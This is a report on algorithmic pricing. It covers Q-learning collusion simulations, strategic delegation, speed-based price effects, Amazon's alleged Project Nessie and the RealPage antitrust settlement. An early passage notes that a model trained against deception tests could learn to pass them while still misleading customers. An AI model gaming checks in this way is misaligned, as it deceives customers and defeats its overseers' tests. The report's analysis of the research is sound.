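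The reviewer also needs evidence about the goal from a source other than the proxy. Manheim recommends secret measures to stop people from gaming a target. A firm has to give a program its objective, but it can keep a separate measure, such as returns or complaints, out of the program's training and use it only to check the program. El and Zou suggest using tests for deception during training, but a model could then learn to pass them while misleading customers in ways the tests do not cover.

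None of this helps if the people who receive the evidence have a stake in the old target. Wells Fargo's investigators and Facebook's researchers both found the problem and reported it, but the executives who could change the target were still relying on it to grow the business.

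## How separate learning algorithms come to charge high prices

A firm can give its pricing software the right objective, the firm's long-run profit, and customers may still pay more than in a competitive market. This can happen when rivals' programs learn at the same time, because the profit each program earns from a price depends on its rivals' prices.

Economists have mostly studied this problem with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. It keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Researchers like it because it is simple and because they can look up what a trained program would do in every situation.

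### One step of Q-learning

The program keeps a table of values, with one cell for each combination of situation and price. After every period it changes one cell:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, or state, in which the seller chose its price, and $a$ is the price it chose. It then earned a profit of $\pi$ and moved to a new state, $s'$. The term with "max" is the highest value in the table for that new state, and $\delta$ is the discount factor. The learning rate, $\alpha$, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the new evidence gets.

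Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, work through a version with only two prices. They use the market from the first section of this report, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. A seller's profit per period is:

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.2229 | 0.3679 |
| Seller charges 1.93 | 0.1180 | 0.3375 |

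The state is the pair of prices from the previous period. There are four possible pairs and two prices, so the table has eight cells. Each cell starts with the value of charging its price forever against a rival that picks at random. The low price earns an average of 0.2954 per period, so with a discount factor of 0.95 its cells start at $0.2954/(1-0.95)=5.908$. The cells for the high price start at 4.555.

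Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 last period and, as an experiment, both happen to do so again. The seller earns 0.3375 and stays in the same state, where the highest value is 5.908. With a learning rate of 0.15, the new value of the high price is

$$0.85\times4.555+0.15\times(0.3375+0.95\times5.908)=4.764.$$

The low price of 1.47 still has the higher value, 5.908, so the seller will go back to it as soon as it stops experimenting. The high price can overtake the low one only after many more lucky coincidences like this.

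If both sellers kept charging 1.93, the value of the high price would climb towards $0.3375/0.05=6.75$. Two sellers who always charge 1.47 get 4.46. Whether the high price lasts depends on what follows a price cut. Suppose one seller undercuts, both charge 1.47 in the next period, and both then return to 1.93. The cut is worth $0.3679+0.95\times0.2229+0.95^2\times6.75=6.67$, slightly less than 6.75, so a program with accurate values will keep charging 1.93.

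### Two sellers with fifteen prices

Calvano and colleagues ran the same kind of program with 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. Each seller's state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 225 states and 3,375 cells. The programs did not communicate and had no information about demand or each other.

At first the programs chose prices at random, and they experimented less as time passed. In period $t$, the probability of a random price was $e^{-\beta t}$. In the main experiment $\beta$ was 0.000004, so the probability was still 67 percent after 100,000 periods but below 2 percent after a million. The researchers ran 1,000 separate markets and stopped each one when neither program's highest-rated price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all the markets settled, after about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on how much the programs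 experimented.

With two sellers, the average profit gain was 0.85, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and rate of experimentation. With three sellers it was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56. Part of this drop may come from poorer learning, because four sellers need tables with more than 750,000 cells. When three sellers experimented more, the gain rose to about 0.75. In older laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, though some later experiments found more of it.

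Differences in cost between the sellers reduced the gain only moderately. A competitor that entered and left the market at random reduced it more, to below 0.60, and made price cuts profitable in a sizable share of cases. Firms enter and leave real markets too, so this result is probably a better guide to them than the gain of 0.85.

To test whether the programs had learned to retaliate, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period and then let both follow their learned strategies. In the many markets where both sellers had settled at 1.78, for example, the other seller responded by lowering its price about 13 percent, to roughly 1.55. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The seller forced to cut its price earned 3 to 4 percent less discounted profit than it would have without the cut. When the researchers chose the cut that would earn the most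 in a single period, it was unprofitable overall in more than 95 percent of cases.

When one seller cut its price only slightly, from 1.78 to 1.74, both charged about 1.55 in the next period. A system that was only drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away from it.

### Sellers who take turns

In that experiment both sellers set their prices simultaneously, which real shops rarely do. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had two Q-learning sellers take turns instead. Their products are identical, so the cheaper seller gets every customer. On its turn, a seller considers only its rival's current price. Its own price then stays fixed for two periods, so each update uses the profit from both periods plus the next value in the table.

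In the final working-paper version, Klein first gave the sellers seven prices to choose from and ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 periods each. In 667 of them, profits ended above the competitive benchmark and neither seller could have gained by changing its strategy. In 241 of those, the sellers reached the monopoly price. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in these runs, a short price war followed that cost that seller more than it had gained from the cut. Prices then jumped back to the monopoly level.

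With 25 prices, almost none of the simulations reached such an equilibrium. The sellers undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped to a high price, and the process started again. This pattern, called an Edgeworth cycle, is common in petrol markets. In each simulation the same seller always made the jump, while the other waited and took most of the profit. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. But the seller that kept jumping could usually have done better with another strategy, so the high prices came partly from a failure to learn.

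### Retaliation or incomplete learning

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices even among programs that had no memory of past prices, and so could not retaliate, and among programs that maximized only the current period's profit, and so had no incentive to avoid retaliation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this "spurious" collusion and argue that it comes from how those programs explored.

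Asker and his co-authors gave every price a starting value far above anything it could earn. A program tries one price, earns less than that value, lowers the value and moves on to another price, so it explores without random choices. But it can also stop trying a good price too early. Suppose two sellers of the same product both charge 1.60 and split the market. Either could win every customer by charging 1.50. But one seller last tried 1.50 when its rival was charging 1.30, sold nothing and lowered its value for 1.50. Something similar happened to the other seller, so neither tries 1.50 again.

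Prices that are high by mistake are less likely to last than prices sustained by retaliation, because a firm with better software can profit by undercutting them. Researchers can tell the two apart by making retaliation impossible or pointless and seeing whether prices fall. In the 2020 experiment, prices fell in both cases. When the algorithms had no memory, the profit gain was only slightly more than the spacing of the available prices could explain. When the discount factor was cut from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain dropped from 0.85 to 0.16, of which the spacing of prices could account for about 0.12.

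The 2023 reply repeats the test in the kind of market Asker and his co-authors used, where each unit costs 1 to supply and customers will pay up to 2. Programs without memory that experimented at random almost always settled at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs that started with inflated values settled at much higher prices. Programs with memory that experimented at random charged competitive prices when the discount factor was low, but earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits when it was high enough. These results are good evidence that inflated starting values can cause the mistake and that random experimentation can prevent it.

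Asker and his co-authors also tested programs that update their estimates for every price at once, by working out what each price would have earned. Den Boer and colleagues say this led to competitive prices, and conclude that a slightly more intelligent program can remove the problem. The 2023 reply argues that such programs need information about how the market works, and that Asker and his co-authors had also instructed theirs to expect competitive behaviour from rivals. It adds that some genuine collusion still emerged where it was feasible.

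Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who studied Q-learning in a model of energy markets, blame "seemingly collusive outcomes" on too little experimentation. They also doubt that forcing a price cut for one period can reveal a punishment scheme. In separate work, Lambin and Andréa Epivent found that the programs from the 2020 experiment retaliate against price increases as well as price cuts. Retaliating against increases is odd if the purpose is to protect a high price. Calvano and colleagues concede that it is puzzling, but point out that some textbook strategies for collusion do the same.

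Den Boer and colleagues use an example with two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, to show how a test that forces one seller to cut its price can mislead. Sellers A and B both charge 1.93. If A undercuts, both charge 1.47 in the next period and then return to 1.93, so undercutting lowers A's profit, which looks like punishment. But if B undercuts, A keeps charging 1.93. B could undercut in every period and earn 0.3679 a period instead of 0.3375, but it has not learned to do so. The high price therefore depends on B's mistake, which a test that forces only A to cut will miss.

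Researchers can catch this with a further check. They can see each program's full strategy, so they can calculate the best possible reply to it and compare the profit from that reply with what the other program actually earns. B is giving up about 8 percent of what it could earn. In the 2020 experiment, the programs gave up only 0.2 percent on average, and in about half of the markets neither seller could have gained by changing its strategy. If prices are well above the competitive level and neither seller can gain by cutting them, something must be making price cuts unprofitable. Den Boer and colleagues object that small losses do not prove collusion, but this objection is weak when prices are also high.

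Their own simulations are a stronger reason for doubt. With two prices to choose from, only about 43 percent of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium where both sellers rewarded high prices and punished cuts, and neither could gain by changing strategy. Yet both charged the high price about 75 percent of the time. The result also depends heavily on how slowly experimentation fades during training. When it faded 100 times faster, the share of runs that ended in such an equilibrium fell from 46 percent to 1 percent.

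So retaliation probably explains most of the high prices in the 2020 experiment, but not high prices from Q-learning in general. An authority that finds high prices in a market with learning software can't assume either cause without testing the programs.

### Years of training and identical software

Learning to collude takes these programs a long time. At one typical setting, the sellers in the 2020 experiment needed 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that profits start to rise well before the programs settle.

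Den Boer and colleagues sharpen the objection. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a firm cares very little about the distant future. In this market, everything it earns after period 165 adds less than a thousandth to the total value of its profits. At five minutes per period, those 165 periods last less than 14 hours. During that time, the programs choose their prices at random at least 164 times on average, so the later profit from collusion is worth almost nothing to the firm.

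A more patient firm would care about later profits, but Q-learning works badly when the discount factor is very close to 1. In the two-price simulations, the share of runs that ended in collusion fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1. Some settings may make a firm patient enough and still let its program learn, but someone would have to search for them, and the collusion would then be less accidental.

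The sellers earn more than the competitive profit while they are choosing prices at random, because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price and a random choice averages 1.70. If the available prices were spread evenly around the competitive price, sellers choosing at random would earn over a fifth less than the competitive profit.

Firms could address the time problem by training the software in a simulation before using it. Calvano and colleagues tested part of this idea by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. However, the new partners had trained in the same market with the same method, which real competitors could not count on.

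Faster learning methods are a better answer to the criticism of Q-learning. The 2023 reply cites work by Kevin Frick on programs that learn values and a pricing policy together. These programs reached genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning, without any instruction to collude. Den Boer and colleagues think it should be possible to build well-performing software that learns to collude, but they don't think Q-learning qualifies.

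The other practical objection is that both sellers use the same program. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* points out that they also start at the same moment, with the same settings and list of prices. Both keep using Q-learning even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperformed it. Two firms would probably need an explicit agreement to arrange all this, and then ordinary competition law would apply.

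This objection weakens the concern about accidental collusion between firms that choose their software independently. It is less persuasive when rivals buy from the same vendor, because they may then use the same program without having agreed to. It is also unclear whether different programs would compete harder. Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that almost all the research has used identical algorithms. In Lee's tests with language models, mixing different models did not by itself reduce collusion.

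### German petrol stations

Simulations can't show how often any of this happens in real markets. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what the fuel costs it.

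No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from prices. They looked for abrupt, lasting changes in measures such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to a rival. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method works. It will still misclassify some stations, for example if a new manager started changing prices more often by hand.

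Stations also do not adopt software at random. A station losing a price war might buy it to cope, and its low margins would then lead researchers to underestimate the software's effect on margins. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument, meaning something that affects a station's margins only by changing whether the station adopts. When headquarters adopts the software, all of the brand's stations become more likely to use it, whatever local competition they face. The estimate would be wrong if headquarters made another change at the same time that also affected margins, such as a new way of buying fuel.

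Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it, and where there were three, only if all of them had. Unlike an average increase, this pattern is evidence against better demand forecasting as the cause, since better forecasting should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors and at stations whose competitors had not adopted.

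An early draft by Assad and the same co-authors estimated that margins rose 9 percent at stations that adopted pricing algorithms and had local competitors, and 28 percent in two-station markets where both had adopted them. The estimates changed in later versions, so the pattern is more reliable than these percentages. Margins are a small part of what drivers pay. A 28 percent increase on a margin of 8 cents a litre would add about 2 cents a litre.

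Klein points out that the higher margins appeared gradually, as they would if the programs were learning to coordinate, but the researchers never saw the software. The 2023 reply acknowledges that studies like this typically cannot identify what causes the high prices. Stations could also have reached those prices with fast, fixed pricing rules that involve no learning.

Researchers have added little field evidence since. The CMA's March 2026 review cited only the German study and a 2025 paper by Leon Musolff on online sellers, and said there was "no overall consensus". In October, Lee called the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "substantial", but he relied on much the same studies. The CMA's description seems fairer for learned collusion, since only the German study has a pattern that suggests learning, and nobody has examined the programs used in that market.

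## How speed and fixed pricing rules raise prices

The German petrol stations may have raised their margins without any program learning to retaliate. When a firm commits to a pricing rule, or updates its prices more slowly than its rivals, it changes which prices are profitable for them, and that alone can push prices up. Economists worked out the basic logic in the 1980s while studying owners and managers.

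### Why an owner might not ask for profit

Meccheri and Fanti (2012) trace the theory of strategic delegation to work by Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas between 1985 and 1987. In those early models, each owner first chooses an incentive scheme that mixes profit and sales. The managers then compete, knowing each other's schemes.

Suppose two factories make identical coats and each has to decide how many to produce. If they make $q_1$ and $q_2$ thousand coats, the price exceeds the cost of a coat by $30-q_1-q_2$ pounds. A manager who maximizes profit at the first factory sets $q_1=(30-q_2)/2$. When both managers maximize profit, each factory makes 10,000 coats and earns £10 on each, for a profit of £100,000.

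Now one owner tells her manager to put a weight of 70 percent on profit and 30 percent on revenue. If a coat costs £20 to make and sells for $P$, the manager maximizes

$$0.7(P-20)q+0.3Pq=(P-14)q,$$

so he behaves as if a coat cost £14. He produces more, and the rival cuts its output because the price has fallen. They end up at 14,000 and 8,000 coats. The owner who changed the objective earns £112,000 and the other earns £64,000.

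The new objective makes an output of 14,000 coats believable. She could not have got this result by just announcing that output, because the rival knows that if it made only 8,000, a manager who cared about profit would make 11,000.

The other owner can do the same. This table shows one owner's profit in each case:

| | Rival's manager maximizes profit | Rival's manager has the 30 percent weight on revenue |
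|---|---|---|
| Own manager maximizes profit | £100,000 | £64,000 |
| Own manager has the 30 percent weight on revenue | £112,000 | £72,000 |

Each owner does better by adding the weight on revenue, whatever the other does, so both add it. Each factory then makes 12,000 coats, and its profit falls from £100,000 to £72,000. Customers benefit because the price drops from £30 to £26.

Sklivas found that the effect reverses when firms choose prices instead of quantities. A factory's owner gains from making it more aggressive because its rival cuts back when it expands output. But when a shop cuts its price, its rival does the same, so the owner gains from making her shop less aggressive.

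Suppose two shops sell slightly different coats, and a shop that charges $m_1$ pounds above cost sells $33-2m_1+m_2$ coats a week when its rival charges $m_2$ above cost. If both maximize profit, each charges £11 above cost, sells 22 coats and earns £242. But each owner gains by telling her pricing program that a coat costs £1.50 more than it does. If both do this, each charges £12 above the true cost and earns £252, which is a third of the way from the competitive profit to the £272 that each could earn by colluding perfectly.

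The theory holds only if rivals know the objective, believe it will last, and respond as predicted. People do not always respond that way. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, a laboratory study of firms that choose quantities, owners rarely picked the contract with a sales bonus, and managers did not respond to unequal contracts as the theory predicts. Software may fit the theory better because a rival can change its own price and watch how the program responds, even though it can't read the program's objective.

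### Slow sellers and fast sellers

A firm can also commit itself to a price by being slow to change it. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine, such as Claritin and Zyrtec, at five large online US retailers. Their online appendix lists more than 3.5 million observations. Some retailers updated prices once a week, some once a day, and some within the hour. The faster retailers reacted to price changes by slower rivals. MacKay and Brown told the CMA that the faster retailers also charged substantially less for the medicines.

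Suppose one of the two coat shops sets its price every Monday and the other reprices every hour. If the slow shop charges £$m_{\text{slow}}$ above cost, the fast shop's most profitable reply is to charge £$(33+m_{\text{slow}})/4$ above cost. For every £1 that the slow shop adds to its price, the fast shop adds 25p. The slow shop therefore loses fewer customers by raising its price than it would if the fast shop's price stayed fixed, and its most profitable price is £11.79 above cost. The fast shop then charges £11.20 above cost.

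Both prices are above £11, although neither shop has threatened or punished the other. The slow shop earns £243 and the fast one £251, compared with £242 each when they set prices simultaneously. The fast shop's speed makes the higher prices possible, even though its lower price makes it look like the aggressive competitor. The slow shop has no reason to catch up, since its profit would fall back to £242.

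To estimate the size of this effect, Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the retailers' prices and simulated what the retailers would charge if they all set prices simultaneously. Average prices were about 5 percent higher with the retailers' actual differences in technology than with simultaneous pricing. This estimate depends on the model, because the researchers never observed these retailers without the software. Fast retailers could also be cheaper for other reasons, such as lower costs. But the evidence that they react to slower rivals comes directly from the timing of price changes.

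Some rules raise prices much more. If the fast shop always copies the slow shop's price, the slow shop cannot win customers by undercutting, so its best price is £16.50 above cost, the same as under perfect collusion. This needs a stronger commitment than speed does, because the fast shop must stick to the rule and earn £272 when it could earn £306 that week by charging about £12.38 above cost. According to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*, software lets retailers commit to such rules in the short run.

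MacKay and a co-author argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) that this harm is distinct from collusion and comes from standard features of widely used software. A regulator looking for agreements or punishments would miss it. In the example, requiring both shops to change their prices at the same moment each day would bring prices back to £11, but would also stop the shops from responding quickly to changes in demand.

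### High prices without threats

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) argue that prices can stay high without threats of retaliation and without any seller failing to maximize profit. Many economists hold that at least one of these is necessary. In the paper's model, one seller installs a "no-regret" learning program, which over time earns on average at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. A second seller then enters and chooses a pricing policy that does well against that program.

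In a simple example, two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. Customers will pay up to £100, prices are in whole pounds, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. Ordinary competition would drive the price down to about £1. The second seller tosses a coin each day and charges £100 for heads and £49 for tails, without looking at its rival's price.

The learning program can charge £48 and sell every day, or charge £99 and sell only on heads, which earns £49.50 a day on average. It settles on £99, and the second seller sells at £49 on tails, averaging £24.50 a day. Customers pay £74 on average, and both sellers earn far more than they would from competing. The second seller's prices do not depend on what its rival does, so it cannot be threatening anyone.

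Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices of this kind arise whichever no-regret program the first seller uses, as long as the second earns at least as much as it would from random pricing. Their proofs guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but in their numerical results prices reach about 74 percent of it or more. They also show that prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use certain common no-regret programs. The high prices therefore depend on one seller exploiting how the other learns.

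Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects that this is not collusion, since only one of the two sellers competes. In the example, the coin-tossing seller charges £100 on half of all days and sells nothing on those days, although £98 would have won every customer. A program that was learning to respond to its demand would stop doing this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes an audit for such behaviour, in which the auditor checks whether replacing any price a seller used with another would have earned more on the same occasions. Only the learning program passes this test, and the two sellers cannot both pass while prices stay high.

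Hartline is right that the second seller gives up sales it could have won. But undercutting every day would teach the other program to cut its price, so holding back is a sensible way to pursue long-run profit. Both sides agree that customers pay more, but they disagree about what to call the seller's behavior. The audit would catch the seller under either name if the regulator had enough data on both sellers. The model is also narrow, because it has only two sellers and assumes total demand stays the same whatever they charge.

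### The $23.7 million book

Fixed rules can also raise prices when nobody has thought about how they will interact. In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. As Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

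Eisen watched the two sellers of new copies and worked out their pricing rules, which Adweek quotes. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, because it wanted to have the cheapest new copy. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if someone ordered it, so it needed a margin.

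One full round multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983\times1.270589\approx1.268,$$

an increase of almost 27 percent a day. When profnath charged $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule gave about $2.20 million. Ten more rounds produce $23.7 million, which is where the price peaked on 18 April. A book that started at $50 would take about 55 days to get there.

According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, the price escalation ended when someone at profnath noticed it and cut the price to $106.23. Bordeebook's program then automatically changed its price to $134.97.

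Neither seller gained from this, because nobody pays millions of dollars for a textbook. The rules did not account for demand, so a drop in sales could not stop the rise. If the two multipliers had multiplied to less than 1, the price would have fallen towards zero. A maximum price or a weekly check by a person would have prevented this. Trading programs can also react to each other's prices in this way, and much faster.

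### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of raising prices by exploiting its rivals' pricing rules. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon tested in the early 2010s whether other online stores' software followed its prices, and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price." It then built Project Nessie, an algorithm that predicted whether the store with the lowest price for a product would follow an increase. Amazon raised its price when this was likely, and kept it there if the other store followed.

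Amazon allegedly considered a price increase worth the risk if other stores followed at least 20 percent of the time. At that rate, Amazon breaks even if a successful increase earns four times as much as a failed one loses. Such a low threshold makes sense if failed increases lose little money, and Amazon could reverse them within days.

The FTC alleges that in April 2018, Nessie set the prices of more than 8 million items that customers bought for a total of almost $194 million. Amazon sold fewer items because of the higher prices but, by its own calculations, made over $1 billion in extra profit from 2016 through 2018. It switched Nessie off for Prime Day and the holiday season, when more people were watching its prices, and paused it in 2019. In January 2022, the executive in charge of Amazon's stores asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie" again.

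In Search Engine Land's *Amazon's 'secret ad pricing scheme' revealed in previously redacted documents*, Amazon responds that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. A spokesman said Amazon used it to stop price matching from producing unsustainably low prices. He said it ran for a few years on a subset of products, did not work as intended, and was scrapped. The stated purpose is plausible, since programs that match each other's prices can push them down. But the FTC alleges that Amazon was already selling these products at a profit, and the claim that the tool did not work as intended is hard to reconcile with the profits Amazon allegedly credited to it.

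Amazon also argued that the law lets a company set its own prices, even if others choose to follow. Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let the claim go ahead in his *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024). He accepted that parallel pricing without an agreement can be lawful. But the FTC had sued over Nessie under a law against "unfair methods of competition", which reaches further than the ban on agreements. He held that the FTC had alleged enough evidence of an anticompetitive purpose. At that stage he had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not decide whether they are. His *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Counts XIV, XV, and XIX* (March 2025) dismissed a consumer-fraud claim by New Jersey that also relied on Nessie.

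Nessie is one part of a larger case in which the FTC and a group of states accuse Amazon of illegally maintaining a monopoly. The trial is set for 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). The two sides have since argued over whether to postpone it because of another trial in California, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. The date still stood at the end of November 2026, when *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reported that both sides had answered each other's final requests before trial. Their replies are due on 23 December, and Judge Chun will decide the case without a jury.

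## Shared pricing software and antitrust law

The law that the FTC is using against Project Nessie does not require proof of an agreement, but customers cannot sue under it. They mostly rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that restrain trade but does not stop a firm from raising its prices on its own. Section 1 is hard to apply to competitors who rent pricing software from the same vendor, because each has a contract with the vendor but may never have spoken to the others.

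### How one vendor can align rivals' prices

Suppose two landlords own similar apartment blocks on the same street and advertise two-bedroom apartments at $1,800 a month. One quietly gives new tenants a free month, which cuts the average rent over a year to $1,650 a month. The other can't see this from the advertisements. But if both landlords' signed leases go into one vendor's database, the software can detect the discount and respond to it. Secret discounts often break up cartels, because a seller that nobody catches gains customers without facing retaliation. Pooled private data expose these discounts and also show when a competitor is nearly full, so a landlord with empty apartments knows there is less need to cut the rent.

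A common pricing model can align prices even if it uses no private data. Two landlords who use the same model will react to a local factory closing in the same way, and each can expect the other to do so. The vendor may also prefer a model that raises its customers' combined profit, since satisfied landlords renew their contracts. But a common model does not always raise prices. If it forecasts weak demand more accurately, both landlords may cut rents sooner.

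The alignment breaks down if landlords often overrule the software. A vendor can protect it by making refusals inconvenient, such as by applying recommendations automatically or asking for a written reason for each override. Even a small obstacle can discourage overrides, as it did for the hotel managers who had to open another screen to choose their own price.

### When contracts with a vendor become an agreement between rivals

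American courts do not treat tacit collusion as an agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court called it "not in itself unlawful". European Union law is slightly broader because Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which firms stop short of a full agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of competing. But the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. If two firms' separate programs learn to keep prices high, as in the Q-learning simulations, neither law clearly applies, because nobody has communicated or made an agreement.

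Lawyers call an agreement that runs through a third party "hub-and-spoke". The vendor is the hub, its contracts with the competing firms are the spokes, and an understanding among the firms is the rim. Without that understanding, there are only separate contracts, which courts judge much more leniently.

Competitors rarely put their agreements with each other in writing, so courts infer them from circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors and asked each to make other cinemas charge a minimum ticket price. The letter named all eight, so each knew the others had received the same request. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business, yet they went along with the main demands. The Supreme Court found that the distributors had an agreement, even though there was no direct evidence that they had talked to each other.

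The EU's closest precedent is a 2016 Court of Justice ruling on Eturas, a Lithuanian travel-booking software system. Its operator capped online discounts at 3 percent and announced the cap to travel agencies through the system's messages. The Court held that national courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had colluded, unless they had distanced themselves from the cap.

A useful test is whether a firm would have started using the shared software if its competitors had not. A landlord may buy software that saves staff time regardless of what other landlords do. But it has much less reason to give its private lease data to a company that also advises a competitor unless that competitor does the same. In December 2023, the federal judge in Tennessee handling renters' lawsuits against RealPage, a rent-pricing company, used similar reasoning to let the main case proceed,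 because the landlords had supplied their data knowing that RealPage required the same from their competitors.

Under their strictest rule, American courts condemn ordinary price-fixing "per se", or without asking whether it did harm. For other agreements they use the "rule of reason", which requires proof that the harm to competition outweighs any benefit. The Tennessee judge chose the rule of reason, but a year later a judge in Seattle chose the per se rule in a similar case about software from Yardi. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) surveyed rulings by the lower federal courts and found varying results.

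### The RealPage case

RealPage is the largest American provider of rent-pricing software for apartment blocks. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, drew on rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, expected occupancy and other data from the programs that landlords use to run their buildings. In AI Revenue Management, one model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and two others predicted whether current tenants would renew. The software used these predictions to estimate supply and demand at each building, then recommended rents.

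In August 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, and in January 2025 they added six landlords as defendants. They alleged that the landlords had agreed to share private data through RealPage and to align their pricing by using software designed for that purpose. They also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software, alleging that other vendors could not compete without a similar pool of landlords' data.

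Some of the alleged alignment came from "guardrails", rules that overrode the model. Suppose competitors' rents gave a building a floor of $1,500 and a ceiling of $1,900. If demand was weak and the model calculated a rent of $1,400, the software recommended $1,500. If demand was strong and the model calculated $2,000, the software could recommend $2,000, despite the ceiling. If both cases were equally likely, the average recommendation would be $1,750, compared with $1,700 for the model alone.

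The Justice Department also had more traditional evidence. Competing landlords allegedly discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage organized, and RealPage and its customers used the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships" about the software.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department on 24 November 2025. The main terms follow the allegations closely:

| Part of the system | What the government alleged | What the settlement requires |
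|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | It used competitors' private data | It may use only the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | It used competitors' private data | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Guardrails | Rents could go above the ceiling but not below the floor | Rents may pass both limits by the same percentage, which the landlord chooses |
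| Accepting recommendations | Design features helped align landlords' prices | RealPage may not require or reward acceptance, and each landlord configures automatic acceptance |
| Meetings | Landlords discussed strategy and private data | RealPage may not host discussions of pricing strategies or of trends based on private data |

The settlement bars RealPage's existing models from using location data more detailed than the state, and bars new models trained on private data from distinguishing between places within the country. A monitor will check compliance for three years, or up to four and a half if the government extends the term. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, Newsday reported.

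The settlement's ban on using private data to recommend rents removes the most serious problem, so a critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* went too far in saying the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". But the settlement leaves much of the common model in place. Landlords on the same street can still use one model trained partly on each other's old leases, and the software can still react to advertised rents.

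The government was still defending the deal in court in May 2026 (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). RealPage had already agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them. It later argued that the deal left the states with nothing to sue over, and the states asked the court to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

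Several landlords have made their own deals. In March 2026 the judge approved the federal settlement with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments. Courthouse News reported that Greystar had also agreed to pay nine states $7 million. LivCor reached a deal for the same amount, and the court approved it in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

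The renters' lawsuits in Tennessee brought in much more money. The court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million with RealPage and landlords, according to an October filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The defendants deny wrongdoing, and because they settled, no trial decided whether they had broken the law. Five attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders in Tennessee, but a July ruling barred claims on behalf of their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

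### How much the software raised rents

RealPage's main economic defence was that its software helps landlords respond to the market and recommends lower rents when demand is weak. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that it does. They identified by hand which property managers had adopted pricing software and combined this with data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Rents rose more in booms and fell more in downturns at buildings using the software than at other buildings in the same market.

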